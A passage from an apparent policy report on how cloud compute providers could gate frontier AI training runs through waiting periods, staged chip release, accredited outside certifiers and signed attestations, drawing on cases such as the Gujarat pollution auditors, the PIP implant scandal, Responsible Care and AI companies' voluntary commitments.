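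The wait would begin when a model was ready for use. If the example run finished on 31 May, the developer could not use the model to build its successor until 30 July at the earliest, or 29 August with a 90-day wait. A three-week outside test would fit easily into that time.

Parekh (2026), in the newsletter column *AI*, describes the power to block training as close to a "license to train", because an agency could stop a run even without imminent danger. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes Amodei's view that federal law should mainly be a floor that states could exceed, and that compliance should not protect companies from liability. The FRONTIER Act takes the opposite approach to state law.

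### What Anthropic already does

Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait, which is too short for a three-week test, though Amodei may lengthen it. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that this is far shorter than the wait Amodei recommends for everyone, and attributes the difference to commercial pressure.

The company also put off pre-training its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic would wait longer if it was not satisfied with its progress on safety and security by January. During the delay, it moved staff to security and monitoring, and found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Without a breakdown by severity, the count doesn't show how exposed the company was, but it suggests how much a developer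 can find by checking again before a run. A provider could not have learned any of this from a security certificate it had accepted in October.

In October, Anthropic let in its first embedded team of evaluators, from METR. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) also lists SecureBio and Accenture as evaluators. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that six METR evaluators have access comparable to an employee's, and that Anthropic can remove confidential details but can't veto publication of their conclusions. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

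The redactions prevent the public from checking the reasoning. They would matter less to a compute provider, which needs only a short signed message that the evaluators have seen the results and that the run may continue.

The six METR evaluators also can't read everything. Anthropic's August search for incidents covered roughly 80 million transcripts for each of them. An embedded team will have to use software to choose what to read, and it should test that software before relying on it. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Irene Solaiman, policy chief at Hugging Face, said expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access. Anthropic concedes that there are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators may see or how they should report it.

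### Replies to the outline

David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's science and technology council, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that large companies can afford and start-ups can't. He argued that the costs are fixed, so a big laboratory with one family of models can absorb them, but that the plan can't work for the many small custom models that businesses use (VandeHei and Allen, 2026, *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*). Sacks had already dismissed the fears behind such proposals, saying in a September interview, "I think this is becoming a panic" (CBS News, *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*).

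The objection about small models is weak if the law applies only above a high threshold, since a custom model for one business would fall far below 10^26 operations. The argument about fixed costs is better, and its strength depends on what the law requires. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years, or about $200 million a year, in building capacity for embedded evaluation. For a start-up renting the example cluster for 90 days, spending $200 million would add 13% to 25% to the rent. A team of six, even at $1 million a person, would add less than 1%. Congress could answer much of Sacks's objection by specifying the access evaluators need and letting the size of the team vary with the developer.

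Other critics think the outline does too little. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, written for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, Lifland (2026) supports the risk assessments, tests and embedded evaluators. But Lifland doubts that a tidy process can avoid contested judgments about which runs to block, because the science of risk assessment isn't good enough. Lifland still thinks the government should have the power to block runs, because the alternative is to trust companies to weigh risks to the public against their own benefits.

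Lifland also estimates, using the group's model, that a wait of 60 to 90 days would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two months, and a 14-day wait by about two weeks. The six-week delay to Anthropic's pre-training would postpone dangerous abilities by only two or three days, which Lifland considers a slight underestimate. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimated similarly modest delays to superintelligence of 126 days from a 60-day wait and 37 days from a 14-day wait. Research would continue during the wait with the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

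These estimates are similar partly because they come from the same model of AI progress, and Lifland describes the uncertainty as high. They are evidence that the wait would not gain the extra year or two that Amodei hoped pacing might provide, but they give little reason to doubt its value as time for testing, which is how a provider or evaluator would use it.

OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published the same day as Amodei's proposal, calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. According to VandeHei and Allen, developers would prove their safeguards before crossing each new threshold. This resembles repeated checks, but Parekh points out that OpenAI names no government role or means of enforcement.

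### Releasing computing power in stages

Amodei's five principles include tasks for developers, evaluators and a government agency, but none for compute providers. A provider could do little to enforce the waiting period. It can often tell training from inference, but it can't tell from outside whether a model is writing code for its own successor or for a customer.

In September, Amodei suggested two ways to slow the frontier: limiting the compute that companies spend on improving their models, or blocking models that reach a level of ability without adequate safeguards. Amodei now prefers the second because, as Parekh explains, it rewards developers for making models safer. Lifland prefers the first. A compute limit would give providers a larger role and be much easier for them to enforce, since they could use their invoices. To block a model for inadequate safeguards, they would have to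 act on someone else's finding.

It could do so by releasing the cluster in stages, each after the evaluators sign off. Giving the developer all the chips for a limited number of chip-hours, then renewing the allowance, is simpler than handing over a quarter of the chips first. That quarter, 25,000 chips, would need 46 days to reach 10^26 operations, and the developer would have to reorganise the job as the cluster grew. Limiting chip-hours also avoids arguments about utilization.

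The table divides the run's 216 million chip-hours this way, assuming each test takes a week. Each checkpoint unlocks a later stage, so pre-training never has to wait for results.

| Days | Chip-hours | What the evaluators must sign off first |
|---|---|---|
| 0–23 | 55 million | The evidence the developer supplied before the run |
| 23–46 | 55 million | Tests of the day-12 checkpoint, complete on day 19 |
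| 46–60 | 34 million | Tests of the day-23 checkpoint, complete on day 30 |
| 60–90, reinforcement learning | 72 million | Tests of the day-46 checkpoint, complete on day 53, and of the finished pre-trained model, complete on day 67 |

The developer either loses a week of reinforcement learning or books the cluster for 97 days. The provider could also divide the last stage into weekly allowances and renew each one when the evaluators confirm that they know of no unreported incident. For the sign-off, the provider needs the checkpoint's fingerprint, the date and an answer of "continue" or "do not continue", and it never sees a test score.

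Evaluators don't have this authority today. METR can publish what it finds at Anthropic, but Anthropic still decides whether to train. The developer would have to agree to a contract that makes the next allowance depend on the evaluators' signature and specifies what happens if the evaluators are late. If the chips stop automatically, the developer suffers for someone else's delay, and if they continue automatically, the evaluators' silence counts as consent. Letting the provider grant one extension per stage, of perhaps three days, would cover an ordinary delay without making the signature optional.

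Releasing compute in stages would also give the provider more power over the developer, which is dangerous when the two compete. To limit that power, the contract should require the provider to release the next allowance as soon as a valid signature arrives, and should let the developer appeal a refusal to someone outside both companies. None of this helps when a developer trains on its own chips, because the evaluators would be giving their decision to the company they had just evaluated. A refusal would then bind the developer only if an agency had the power to block the run.

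## Relying on outside certifiers

Before a training run starts, a provider could accept a certificate from an outside body that has examined the developer. A provider that releases chips when evaluators sign off already relies on someone else's judgment. With a certificate, the provider wouldn't need to read test results that it can't interpret and perhaps shouldn't see if it competes with the developer. But the safety of the run would depend on a certifier that the developer has probably chosen and paid.

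### From examination to certificate

Suppose the developer in the running example wants its cluster on 2 March 2027.

1. In November, the developer and the certifier sign a contract. It names the standard, the systems and teams that the certifier may examine, and the secrets it must keep. It also lets the certifier tell the provider if it later withdraws the certificate, which an ordinary confidentiality clause might forbid.
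2. From December to mid-February, the certifier reads the unredacted test records, interviews staff, repeats some of the tests and tries out some of the safeguards, for instance by ordering a job to halt.
3. The certifier gives the developer a full report of the faults it found. The developer fixes them, and the certifier checks the repairs.
4. The certifier issues a short certificate and posts its number, scope and status on a public page.
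5. The provider looks up the number, confirms that it accepts this certifier, and compares the scope and dates with the reservation.
6. During the run, the provider checks the status page daily. The certifier also sends it a signed notice if it suspends or revokes the certificate.

The provider might receive no more than this:

> Certificate 31 of 2027 covers the training run on reservation 4471, up to 100,000 chips and 7.8 × 10^26 operations, and the systems that will hold its weights. It excludes office software. We examined the Developer from 7 December to 12 February against version 2 of the Standard. The Developer met the Standard, with two exceptions that it has since corrected. This certificate is valid from 2 March to 31 May 2027 unless revoked.

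A clerk who knows nothing about AI could notice that the reservation number is wrong, or that the customer has asked for the chips until the end of June.

A certificate can also cover a whole company for a year. This is cheaper, and it suits things that change slowly, such as who can access the weights and whether staff follow the safety framework. It can't cover the test plan for a model designed after the examination. The best compromise would probably be a yearly examination of the company, with a short supplement for each large run.

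Outside certification would also help developers. One that rents from four clouds would go through one examination instead of four, and each cloud would receive a one-page certificate instead of a file of unpublished results. Certification would also largely answer the objection that nobody elected cloud firms to judge AI.

Someone still has to decide which certifiers are good enough. Web browsers, for example, accept a website's certificate only if it comes from an authority that the browser's maker trusts. In 2011, intruders broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch authority, and issued false certificates, including one for Google. Browser makers stopped accepting DigiNotar's certificates, and the firm was bankrupt within weeks. Compute providers could keep a similar list of trusted certifiers, but it would be better for a public body to keep it. Providers invest in some developers and compete with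 others, and a list agreed on by rival providers could raise problems under competition law.

### The White House accord and its deadlines

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which the six companies promised to hire the kind of outside examiner this arrangement needs. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the four layers each company should have: internal controls that monitor its models, an internal team that checks those controls, an independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses whether the controls work, and an independent board committee that receives the reports. The controls should operate during training as well as deployment, whereas most American proposals about release leave out training.

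The accord creates no legal duties. Trump called it "morally binding", but Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, found no enforcement mechanism. The text leaves room for legal requirements later: "Over time, it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations" (quoted in Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*).

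The accord had no dates until the companies met the administration's AI task force on 3 December. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists what they agreed:

| What each company agreed to do | By when |
|---|---|
| Set up its own team to watch over the safety of its models | 31 December 2026 |
| Engage an outside auditor | 31 December 2026 |
| Announce a dated plan for technical controls | 31 December 2026 |
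| Adopt minimum standards of its own for those controls | 31 January 2027 |
| Try to convene independent board members to check that it is keeping to the accord | 31 January 2027 |

The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The order of the existing deadlines is also awkward, because the companies will hire auditors a month before the standards are due. The White House described these as "minimum internal standards" in a statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, so an auditor may check each company against standards that the company wrote for itself.

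A provider handing over a cluster on 2 March could therefore expect, at best, an opinion on whether the controls look well designed. An audit of whether they work over time needs about three months of operation. Controls that start on 31 January will have run for only 30 days by the handover, and will not reach three months until the end of April, two-thirds of the way through the training run.

The companies facing the audits also shaped the text. In *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump's AI industry pledge*, Gold (2026) traced the idea to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, who circulated the draft. Jensen Huang of Nvidia helped to gather support. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) noted in *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as he gathers with tech executives* that both men had played down fears of runaway AI. Audited companies often help to write audit rules, and their involvement here doesn't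 make the promises worthless, but it may help to explain why each company can apparently choose any auditor it likes.

Microsoft and Amazon, two of the largest cloud firms, did not sign the accord, although Microsoft's Satya Nadella and Amazon's Jeff Bezos attended the White House lunch where the others agreed to it (Stan, 2026, *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*). The companies' reasons are unclear. Microsoft seems not to object to all outside scrutiny of its models, since it agreed in May to share early versions with the government (giga.law, *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House*).

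Their signatures would have bound them only as developers, because none of the four layers requires a cloud firm to check its customers. They can also use the accord without signing it. Both rent chips to Anthropic, and Microsoft also supplies OpenAI. If those customers have auditors by January, either cloud firm could ask for an auditor's letter in its next contract.

### Who would accredit the certifiers

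In July 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a US-led standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). Rubio-Licht, citing CNN, reported in September that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing a body that would test advanced models before deployment.

FINRA is a private organisation, funded by its members, that writes rules for American stockbrokers, examines them, and can fine or expel them. It has power over them because the law requires most brokers who deal with the public to join, and because a public agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, supervises it. A similar body for AI without those two features would depend on the goodwill of the companies funding it, and a developer that disliked its findings could leave. Compute providers could partly make up for this by refusing large training runs to non-members. They would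 also need the body to examine plans and safeguards before training, not only finished models.

Elon Musk suggested that rival companies test each other's models. Competitors have the skill and, unlike a paid auditor, a motive to find faults. But they would learn a lot about each other's unreleased models, and a company might be lenient with a rival that was about to test it. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's already public models in 2025, which avoided most of these problems.

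A different proposal is for governments to license private verifiers. *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (Clark and Hadfield, 2019) describes the general scheme. The government sets the outcomes it wants, such as a maximum level of risk, and licenses private firms that can show their methods achieve them. Developers must buy oversight from a licensed firm but can choose which one. Competition should then produce better and cheaper methods than an agency could. But developers may choose the most lenient firm, so the scheme depends on the government noticing when a firm is too lenient and withdrawing its licence.

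Under SB 813, a 2025 California bill that stalled, the attorney general would have licensed organisations to certify models. As introduced, the bill would also have given developers of certified models a defence against some injury lawsuits. Such a defence would attract customers to the certifiers, but it would also make a lenient certificate much more valuable to a careless developer. A compute provider can instead reward certification with access to chips, which leaves victims free to sue.

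In Congress, the FRONTIER Act would require developers to admit outside evaluators, and Rubio-Licht reports that OpenAI supports it. Lori Trahan, one of the bill's sponsors, wants oversight in a civilian agency "where it can be seen and questioned" (Nolan, 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*). By contrast, the director of national intelligence chairs the task force that oversees the accord.

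Secret standards would be a practical problem for certification as well as a democratic one. In August, the White House reviewed a model evaluation framework with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and others but refused to publish it. Fortune's *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026) quotes Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, who objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. A provider can't tell how much assurance a certificate gives if it can't read the standard, and a small developer can't prepare for an examination that only its larger competitors have seen. Certifiers need to keep specific test questions secret, but they can publish the list of subjects and the passing conditions.

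### Who can do the work now

The US government tests AI models mainly through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, in the Department of Commerce. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) describes the centre's agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, and updated ones with Anthropic and OpenAI. The centre gets access to models before their public release, but it evaluates models that already exist, and the government has said that its evaluation framework is not a licensing requirement.

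Outside government, the people with the deepest access are the evaluators now working inside Anthropic and OpenAI. A case at OpenAI suggests why that access matters. Duball cites a New York Times report that OpenAI ignored staff concerns about cybersecurity months before the Hugging Face break-in, and that executives pressed for faster testing. An examiner would probably have missed this by reading only policies and test reports, but would have had a fair chance of finding it by interviewing staff or reading their messages.

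Accounting firms and security testers can already examine access rules, staff accounts and defences against intruders, but few can judge whether a test of biological knowledge elicited all the relevant information the model could produce. A certifier could cover both by hiring specialists for part of the examination, and would then state on the certificate who examined what.

Certificates would also have to state how thorough the examination was. In *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), Miles Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance, from short audits with limited access to continuous verification that could withstand deliberate deception by the company. Without such a scale, a two-week document review could lead to a certificate with the same title as one based on six months of work inside the company.

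These examiners have different financial ties. METR said in 2025 that it took no payment from AI companies for its evaluations, though it accepted free model access and computing credits. Accenture and Anthropic are investing jointly in evaluation, and Accenture also has a business helping other companies adopt Anthropic's models. Accenture may still do careful work, but a compute provider can't see how careful the work was, so it needs to know what usually happens when clients choose and pay their examiners.

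### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

The best evidence comes from an experiment in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. State rules required polluting plants to hire a private auditor every year to measure their air and water pollution and report to the regulator. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, studied 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat for two years. They randomly put 233 under new rules and left the other 240 under the old ones.

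| | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | The plant | Random assignment |
| Who paid | The plant, at a price the two sides negotiated | A central fund, at a fixed fee |
| Who checked the auditor | Hardly anyone | Independent technical staff, who repeated about a fifth of the measurements |
| Reward for accuracy | None | Part of the auditor's pay in the second year |

Under the old rules, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulate matter (soot and dust), when the true share was 59%. Their readings clustered just under the legal limit, which real measurements would not do. Auditors under the new rules were 80% less likely to pass a plant falsely. Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once and reported more truthfully under the new ones, so the improvement didn't come only from replacing dishonest firms with honest ones.

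Plants under the new rules also cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, and most of the reduction came from the worst polluters. The effect is modest, but it is the most important result for a compute provider because it shows that honest certificates can change what certified companies do.

The researchers introduced the changes together, so nobody knows how much of the effect each one produced. A provider that copied only the cheapest part, such as random assignment, would not know how much of the effect to expect. The plants' regulator could also punish serious violations, including by closing a plant. If failing an examination had no consequences for a developer, more truthful reports might not change its behaviour.

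A second difference is that pollution is easy to measure twice. Two technicians at the same chimney should get about the same number, so a false reading stands out. Some claims about a training run can be checked the same way, such as whether a model scored 62% on a fixed test or whether staff can halt a job within 35 seconds. But two honest experts may disagree about whether the remaining risk is low. Back-checks would keep certifiers honest about the measurements behind that judgment, while the judgment itself would need a published argument that other experts can criticise.

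### A certifier that looked where it was told to look

Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French company, made breast implants that at least 300,000 women worldwide received. European law required an outside body to approve its design and manufacturing system. PIP chose and paid TÜV Rheinland, a large German certifier, which certified it from 1997. For years PIP filled most of its implants with a cheap industrial silicone instead of the medical gel described in its approved documents. The fraud lasted until March 2010, when reports of ruptured implants led the French regulator to inspect the factory.

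TÜV Rheinland visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008. It announced every visit, so staff could hide the industrial gel before the inspectors arrived. TÜV Rheinland never tested the implants or inspected PIP's business records. A German patient argued in court that the delivery notes and invoices would have shown that PIP was not using the approved silicone.

The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in 2017 that certifiers had no general legal duty to make surprise visits, test products or read business records, but had to act once they had evidence that something might be wrong. French courts disagreed for years over whether TÜV Rheinland had been negligent, until an appeal court in Paris found in 2021 that it had. A certifier can evidently meet nearly all its requirements and still miss a fraud that affects hundreds of thousands of people.

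An AI developer could deceive a certifier in much the same way, by submitting a safer model than the one it was training or by leaving its riskiest experiments off the list of jobs. The compute provider's billing records are the equivalent of PIP's invoices. As well as looking up the certificate number, the provider should therefore send the certifier its own chip-hour totals, which reveal nothing about the model and which the developer can't edit. If the developer's list accounts for fewer chip-hours than the provider billed, the certifier should ask about the rest.

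### Rules for choosing, paying and checking certifiers

Ideally, an accrediting body would choose the certifier at random from those with the right skills and no financial tie to the developer. A strict certifier would then get as much future work as a lenient one. Random selection would not prevent familiarity, however, because with only four or five candidates, each developer will soon know all of them.

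The compute provider could collect the money, since it already invoices the developer. A levy of half a percent on the example run's rent would raise $4 million to $8 million. This would go into a common fund, from which the accrediting body would pay a fixed fee. Developers that own their chips would have to pay another way, probably under a law.

Rotating examiners reduces the risk that they become too friendly with the client, but a new examiner needs months to learn how the company trains models. In financial auditing, European law generally requires large listed companies to change their audit firm after ten years, while American rules require only the lead partner to change, every five years. Ten years is too long in the AI industry, where methods change yearly. Replacing a third of the examination team each year would keep some knowledge of the company while bringing in people who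 have no friendships with its staff.

Re-checking a certifier's findings deserves at least as much attention as choosing the certifier. Suppose a certificate rests on 50 separate findings, and a second team repeats 10 of them at random. If the certifier falsified five, the second team has a 69% chance of repeating at least one of them. If it falsified only one, the chance is 20%. If a certifier falsifies one finding for each of five clients, and all five certificates are re-checked this way, the chance that at least one falsified finding is repeated rises to 67%. The certifier would lose all five clients if it lost its accreditation.

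Random re-checks should not take up the whole budget, however. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018) reports a separate experiment in Gujarat, in which the same four economists arranged extra inspections of randomly chosen plants. Compliance rose only slightly, which they attributed to poor targeting, since the regulator's own inspectors were better at finding the extreme polluters. A second team should therefore choose some findings at random, so that the certifier can't predict which will be checked, and others because something looks odd. Some visits should also be unannounced. Since the PIP scandal, European rules have required unannounced audits of medical device makers at least once every five years. A 90-day training run should have at least one.

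The accrediting body should publish each certificate's scope, standard, dates and exclusions. It should also record every examination that begins, including those the developer abandons. Otherwise a developer that expects to fail could stop the examination, hire another certifier, and show the provider only the successful result. A record that an examination ended early wouldn't prove anything, but the provider would know to ask why it ended.

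Revoking a certificate in the middle of a run is a hard decision for a certifier, because stopping the cluster wastes millions of dollars' worth of computing power each day and is likely to bring legal threats from the developer. A certifier that can only revoke or stay silent will usually stay silent. It should also be able to suspend a certificate for a few days while it investigates, with protection from lawsuits if it acted in good faith. Miranda Bogen told Rubio-Licht that outside assessment needs channels for telling others about failed checks. A direct line to the compute provider would be one such channel.

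Certifiers should be liable for carelessness, up to a limit they can insure. Duball reports that OpenAI already faces a class action over the Hugging Face break-in, and plaintiffs in a future case might well add the certifier. Unlimited liability for whatever a model does would drive away every examiner except those with nothing to lose. With no liability, certifiers would risk only their reputation, and in Gujarat a reputation for leniency attracted business. A small non-profit couldn't pay much in damages anyway, so the main deterrent has to be the threat of losing accreditation.

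### Whether there are enough examiners

All six signatories of the accord are looking for auditors in the same month, and Illinois will require yearly audits from 2028. Sceptics can reasonably say that requiring certificates would either block training while developers wait for an auditor or leave the audits to consultants who have never trained a model.

The European Union ran short of medical device certifiers after it set much stricter conditions for them in response to the PIP breast implant scandal. Fewer certifiers qualified, and manufacturers had to wait for reviews. In 2023, lawmakers postponed the deadlines for many older devices to the end of 2027 or 2028 because they feared that hospitals would run out of safe products that certifiers hadn't had time to re-examine.

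Frontier AI needs far fewer examinations, though. Epoch AI projects 11 notable models near the frontier in 2030. If developers carry out four qualifying runs for each model, and examining each run takes six people two months, the work would total 528 person-months a year, or 44 people working full time. Even five times that number would be fewer people than one mid-sized accounting office employs.

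Even 44 people with the right experience are hard to find, because AI companies also want to hire them and can offer them shares. Many people who understand frontier training used to work for a developer, and some still own its stock. The accrediting body could bar them from examining that company or its close rivals, but this would shrink the pool further. Central funding helps because the fund can pay higher salaries than a non-profit that relies on grants.

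The shortage of specialists affects only part of the work. Thousands of people can check whether former employees still have accounts or whether a test environment has a route to the internet. The first certificates could cover only such questions and list dangerous abilities and sabotage as "not examined" until there are enough specialists. Providers would then have useful certificates within months, as long as the unexamined areas stayed listed.

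## Whether unverified attestations change behaviour

Until there are enough specialists to examine dangerous abilities and sabotage, a compute provider will often have only the developer's own claims about them. There are two views on what the provider gains by getting those claims in writing.

One view is that signing an attestation takes no effort and doesn't change behaviour. Careful developers would have taken the precautions anyway, careless ones will sign just as readily, and the provider can't tell them apart from its records. Another view is that signing changes behaviour even if nobody checks the statement, because an executive who has to sign will first ask colleagues whether it is true. The document also records what the company said and when, so the company can't later deny having said it and can be punished if it lied.

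If the first view is right, companies that sign should behave like similar companies that don't. If the second is right, signers should behave better, and the difference should grow with the chance of exposure. Other industries have tried both signatures alone and signatures backed by audits, penalties or rewards for informers.

### Chief executives' signatures in the chemical industry

In 1984 a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The American chemical industry's trade association responded in 1989 with Responsible Care, which every member had to join. Its six codes contained more than 100 management practices. Each year a company assessed its own progress, and its chief executive signed the result. No outsider had to verify it, and in the programme's first decade the association never expelled anyone for falling short. The codes also set no targets,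 so a company could meet the requirement for "ongoing reduction" of waste by using less office paper.

King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether the programme's members became cleaner. They used the toxic emissions reports that plants had to file with the US government whether or not they belonged, covering 3,606 plants from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity and compared each plant's emissions with the level expected for its size and branch of the industry.

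Members were dirtier than comparable companies when the programme began, and they improved more slowly afterwards. When King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between plants, the gap in improvement was no longer statistically significant, but that method relies mainly on the few companies that joined or left after 1990. The safest reading is that membership didn't speed up improvement. Emissions fell by nearly half across the industry over the period, so a chief executive could truthfully have signed a statement of progress every year even if the programme caused none of it.

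Companies choose whether to join a self-regulation programme, and their reasons may also affect how much they pollute. To account for this, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, used pressure on a company's other plants. If local politics force Dow to clean up a plant in New Jersey, joining becomes cheaper for Dow as a whole, but that shouldn't directly change what its Louisiana plant emits. Across 2,735 plants from 1988 to 2001, they found that joining led to no average reduction in pollution per employee. In several versions of the analysis, members' toxicity-weighted air pollution was 7% to 9% higher than if they hadn't joined, which cancels about a year of the industry's normal progress.

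The results for accidents were better. Over the same years, membership appears to have prevented between 0.7 and 3 accidents a year per 100 plants, depending on the statistical method. One plausible explanation is that an explosion wrecks the company's own plant, while neighbours bear most of the harm from emissions. Members met often to exchange good practice, and companies had their own reasons to adopt what prevented explosions. If the same holds for AI, a programme of signed statements could help more with the theft of model weights, which every developer wants to prevent, than with dangers that fall mostly on other people.

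The association made outside certification compulsory from 2005. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) found no discernible effect on emissions at 821 plants between 1996 and 2010. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) found no significant effect on accidents at 1,136 facilities. Both studies could have missed a small effect. But the certifiers mainly examined management systems, whereas the randomly assigned auditors in Gujarat measured pollution directly, and plants there became cleaner.

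King believes, in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, that effective programmes discipline their members through outside pressure groups or the threat of regulation, and that they need clear and impartial evaluation. The nuclear industry's programme had both. Its association inspected power plants itself and twice reported its findings to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which ordered a shutdown in one case.

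The number of frontier AI companies is about as small as a nuclear-style programme would need, and the public knows them by name, so a bad developer can't go unnoticed within the industry as a small chemical company could. But AI developers compete much harder than regulated power companies did, and no American regulator can yet shut down a training run. Researchers were also able to detect Responsible Care's failure only because the government already collected emissions data from every plant. No equivalent data exists for AI, so a programme of signed safety statements could fail for years without anyone being able to show it.

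### Claims that anyone could have looked up

The Safe Harbor scheme let American companies receive personal data from the European Union if they certified to the US Department of Commerce that they followed seven privacy principles. The department published a list of members, so anyone could check whether a company claiming to be a member was on it.

Chris Connolly of the consulting firm Galexia found 208 false claims of membership in the Safe Harbor scheme in 2008, 331 in 2010 and 427 in September 2013, when the scheme had fewer than 3,000 members. *EU/US Safe Harbor* (Connolly, 2013), his evidence to a committee of the European Parliament, reported that one claim in seven was false by then. More than a tenth of the false claimants displayed the US Department of Commerce's logo.

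Giving the lists of offenders to the authorities made little difference. The Federal Trade Commission acted against six small companies in 2009 but imposed no real sanctions. Twelve more companies settled in early 2014. According to Winston & Strawn (2014), a law firm, the commission accused them of claiming lapsed certifications, but noted that this didn't necessarily mean they had broken the privacy principles.

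Connolly's counts therefore measure how many companies let their paperwork lapse or never filed it, not how they treated people's data. He also had no comparison group, so he couldn't say whether members protected privacy better than other companies did. Members did improve on what visitors to their websites could see. By 2013 more than 90% had a public privacy policy, but more than 30% still didn't meet the scheme's requirement to say who would handle complaints.

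The false claimants Connolly found included large, well-known companies with hundreds of millions of customers, but no major cloud firm. A compute provider can easily avoid this failure because it has only a few customers to look up and can withhold the chips until the customer's entry is there.

### What AI companies did after promising

AI developers have already made many promises that nobody was responsible for checking. In 2023 fifteen companies made voluntary commitments to the White House, including testing models before release and protecting model weights, and Apple joined them in 2024. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Jennifer Wang, Kayla Huang, Kevin Klyman and Rishi Bommasani turned the eight commitments into a detailed rubric and scored all sixteen companies on public evidence.

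OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was 53%. On protecting model weights the average was 17%, and eleven companies scored zero.

A zero here means the researchers found no public evidence. Companies have good reasons not to describe their defences in detail, so some of the eleven may protect their weights well. The study also has no scores from before the pledges, so it can't show whether they changed anything. It does show that outsiders could not confirm most of what the companies had promised about weights. Unlike the researchers, a provider could ask for the missing evidence in confidence.

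A promise made at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul is easier to judge because it had a deadline and a visible result. Sixteen companies agreed to publish safety frameworks by the next summit, in February 2025, and four more joined later. Only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published one before Seoul. During 2025, METR's count of companies with published frameworks reached twelve. Some of the nine newcomers might have published anyway, since laws requiring frameworks were on the way, but the timing suggests that the promise helped. Eight of the twenty had still published no framework, and missing the deadline had no formal consequence. The published frameworks were also thin, with a median score of 18% from Stelling and colleagues.

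In at least one well-known case, a company did worse at keeping a promise about its internal work. In July 2023 OpenAI said it would dedicate 20% of the computing power it had secured so far to a team working on the control of highly capable AI. Fortune reported in May 2024, citing people familiar with the team, that the team had never received anything close to that share and that managers had repeatedly turned down its requests for chips. By then OpenAI had disbanded the team. The public learned of the shortfall because insiders talked to a journalist. A compute provider would have known how many chips OpenAI rented, but not which of them the team used, unless OpenAI had agreed to label its jobs by team.

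The companies that made these promises would also sign attestations before a training run, so this evidence is more relevant than the evidence on chemicals or privacy. It is also the weakest methodologically, because nobody knows what the companies would have done without the promises. Its most useful lesson is to word promises so that outsiders can check them by a fixed date. The Seoul promise met that standard, and a majority of companies kept it, though often late or minimally.

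### Whether the act of signing makes people honest

For several years governments thought people would fill in forms more honestly if the signature was moved to the top. The idea came from a 2012 paper in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, which reported that people cheated less if they signed a declaration of honesty before filling in a form. Its evidence came from two laboratory experiments, with 101 and 60 participants, and a field experiment on 13,488 car insurance policies.

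Five of the original authors and two other researchers later tested the claim again. Kristal, Whillans and colleagues (2020), in *Signing at the beginning versus at the end does not decrease dishonesty*, reported six experiments with 5,794 participants in total. In one, people rolled a twelve-sided die twice and reported the sum, with higher sums earning more lottery tickets. Honest reports would have averaged 13. Reports from people who signed first averaged 14.76 and the others' averaged 14.48, so both groups cheated a little and signing first didn't help. The sixth experiment repeated one of the original laboratory studies with 1,235 people, and the position of the signature again made no difference.

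The researchers also re-examined the insurance data and found that, before the experiment began, the cars in one group had on average about 15,000 more miles on the odometer than those in the other, which random assignment should have prevented. In 2021 Data Colada, a blog where behavioural scientists examine published research, presented evidence that someone had fabricated the insurance data, and the journal retracted the paper that year. Data Colada's 2023 post *Clusterfake* reported signs of tampering in one of the laboratory studies as well.

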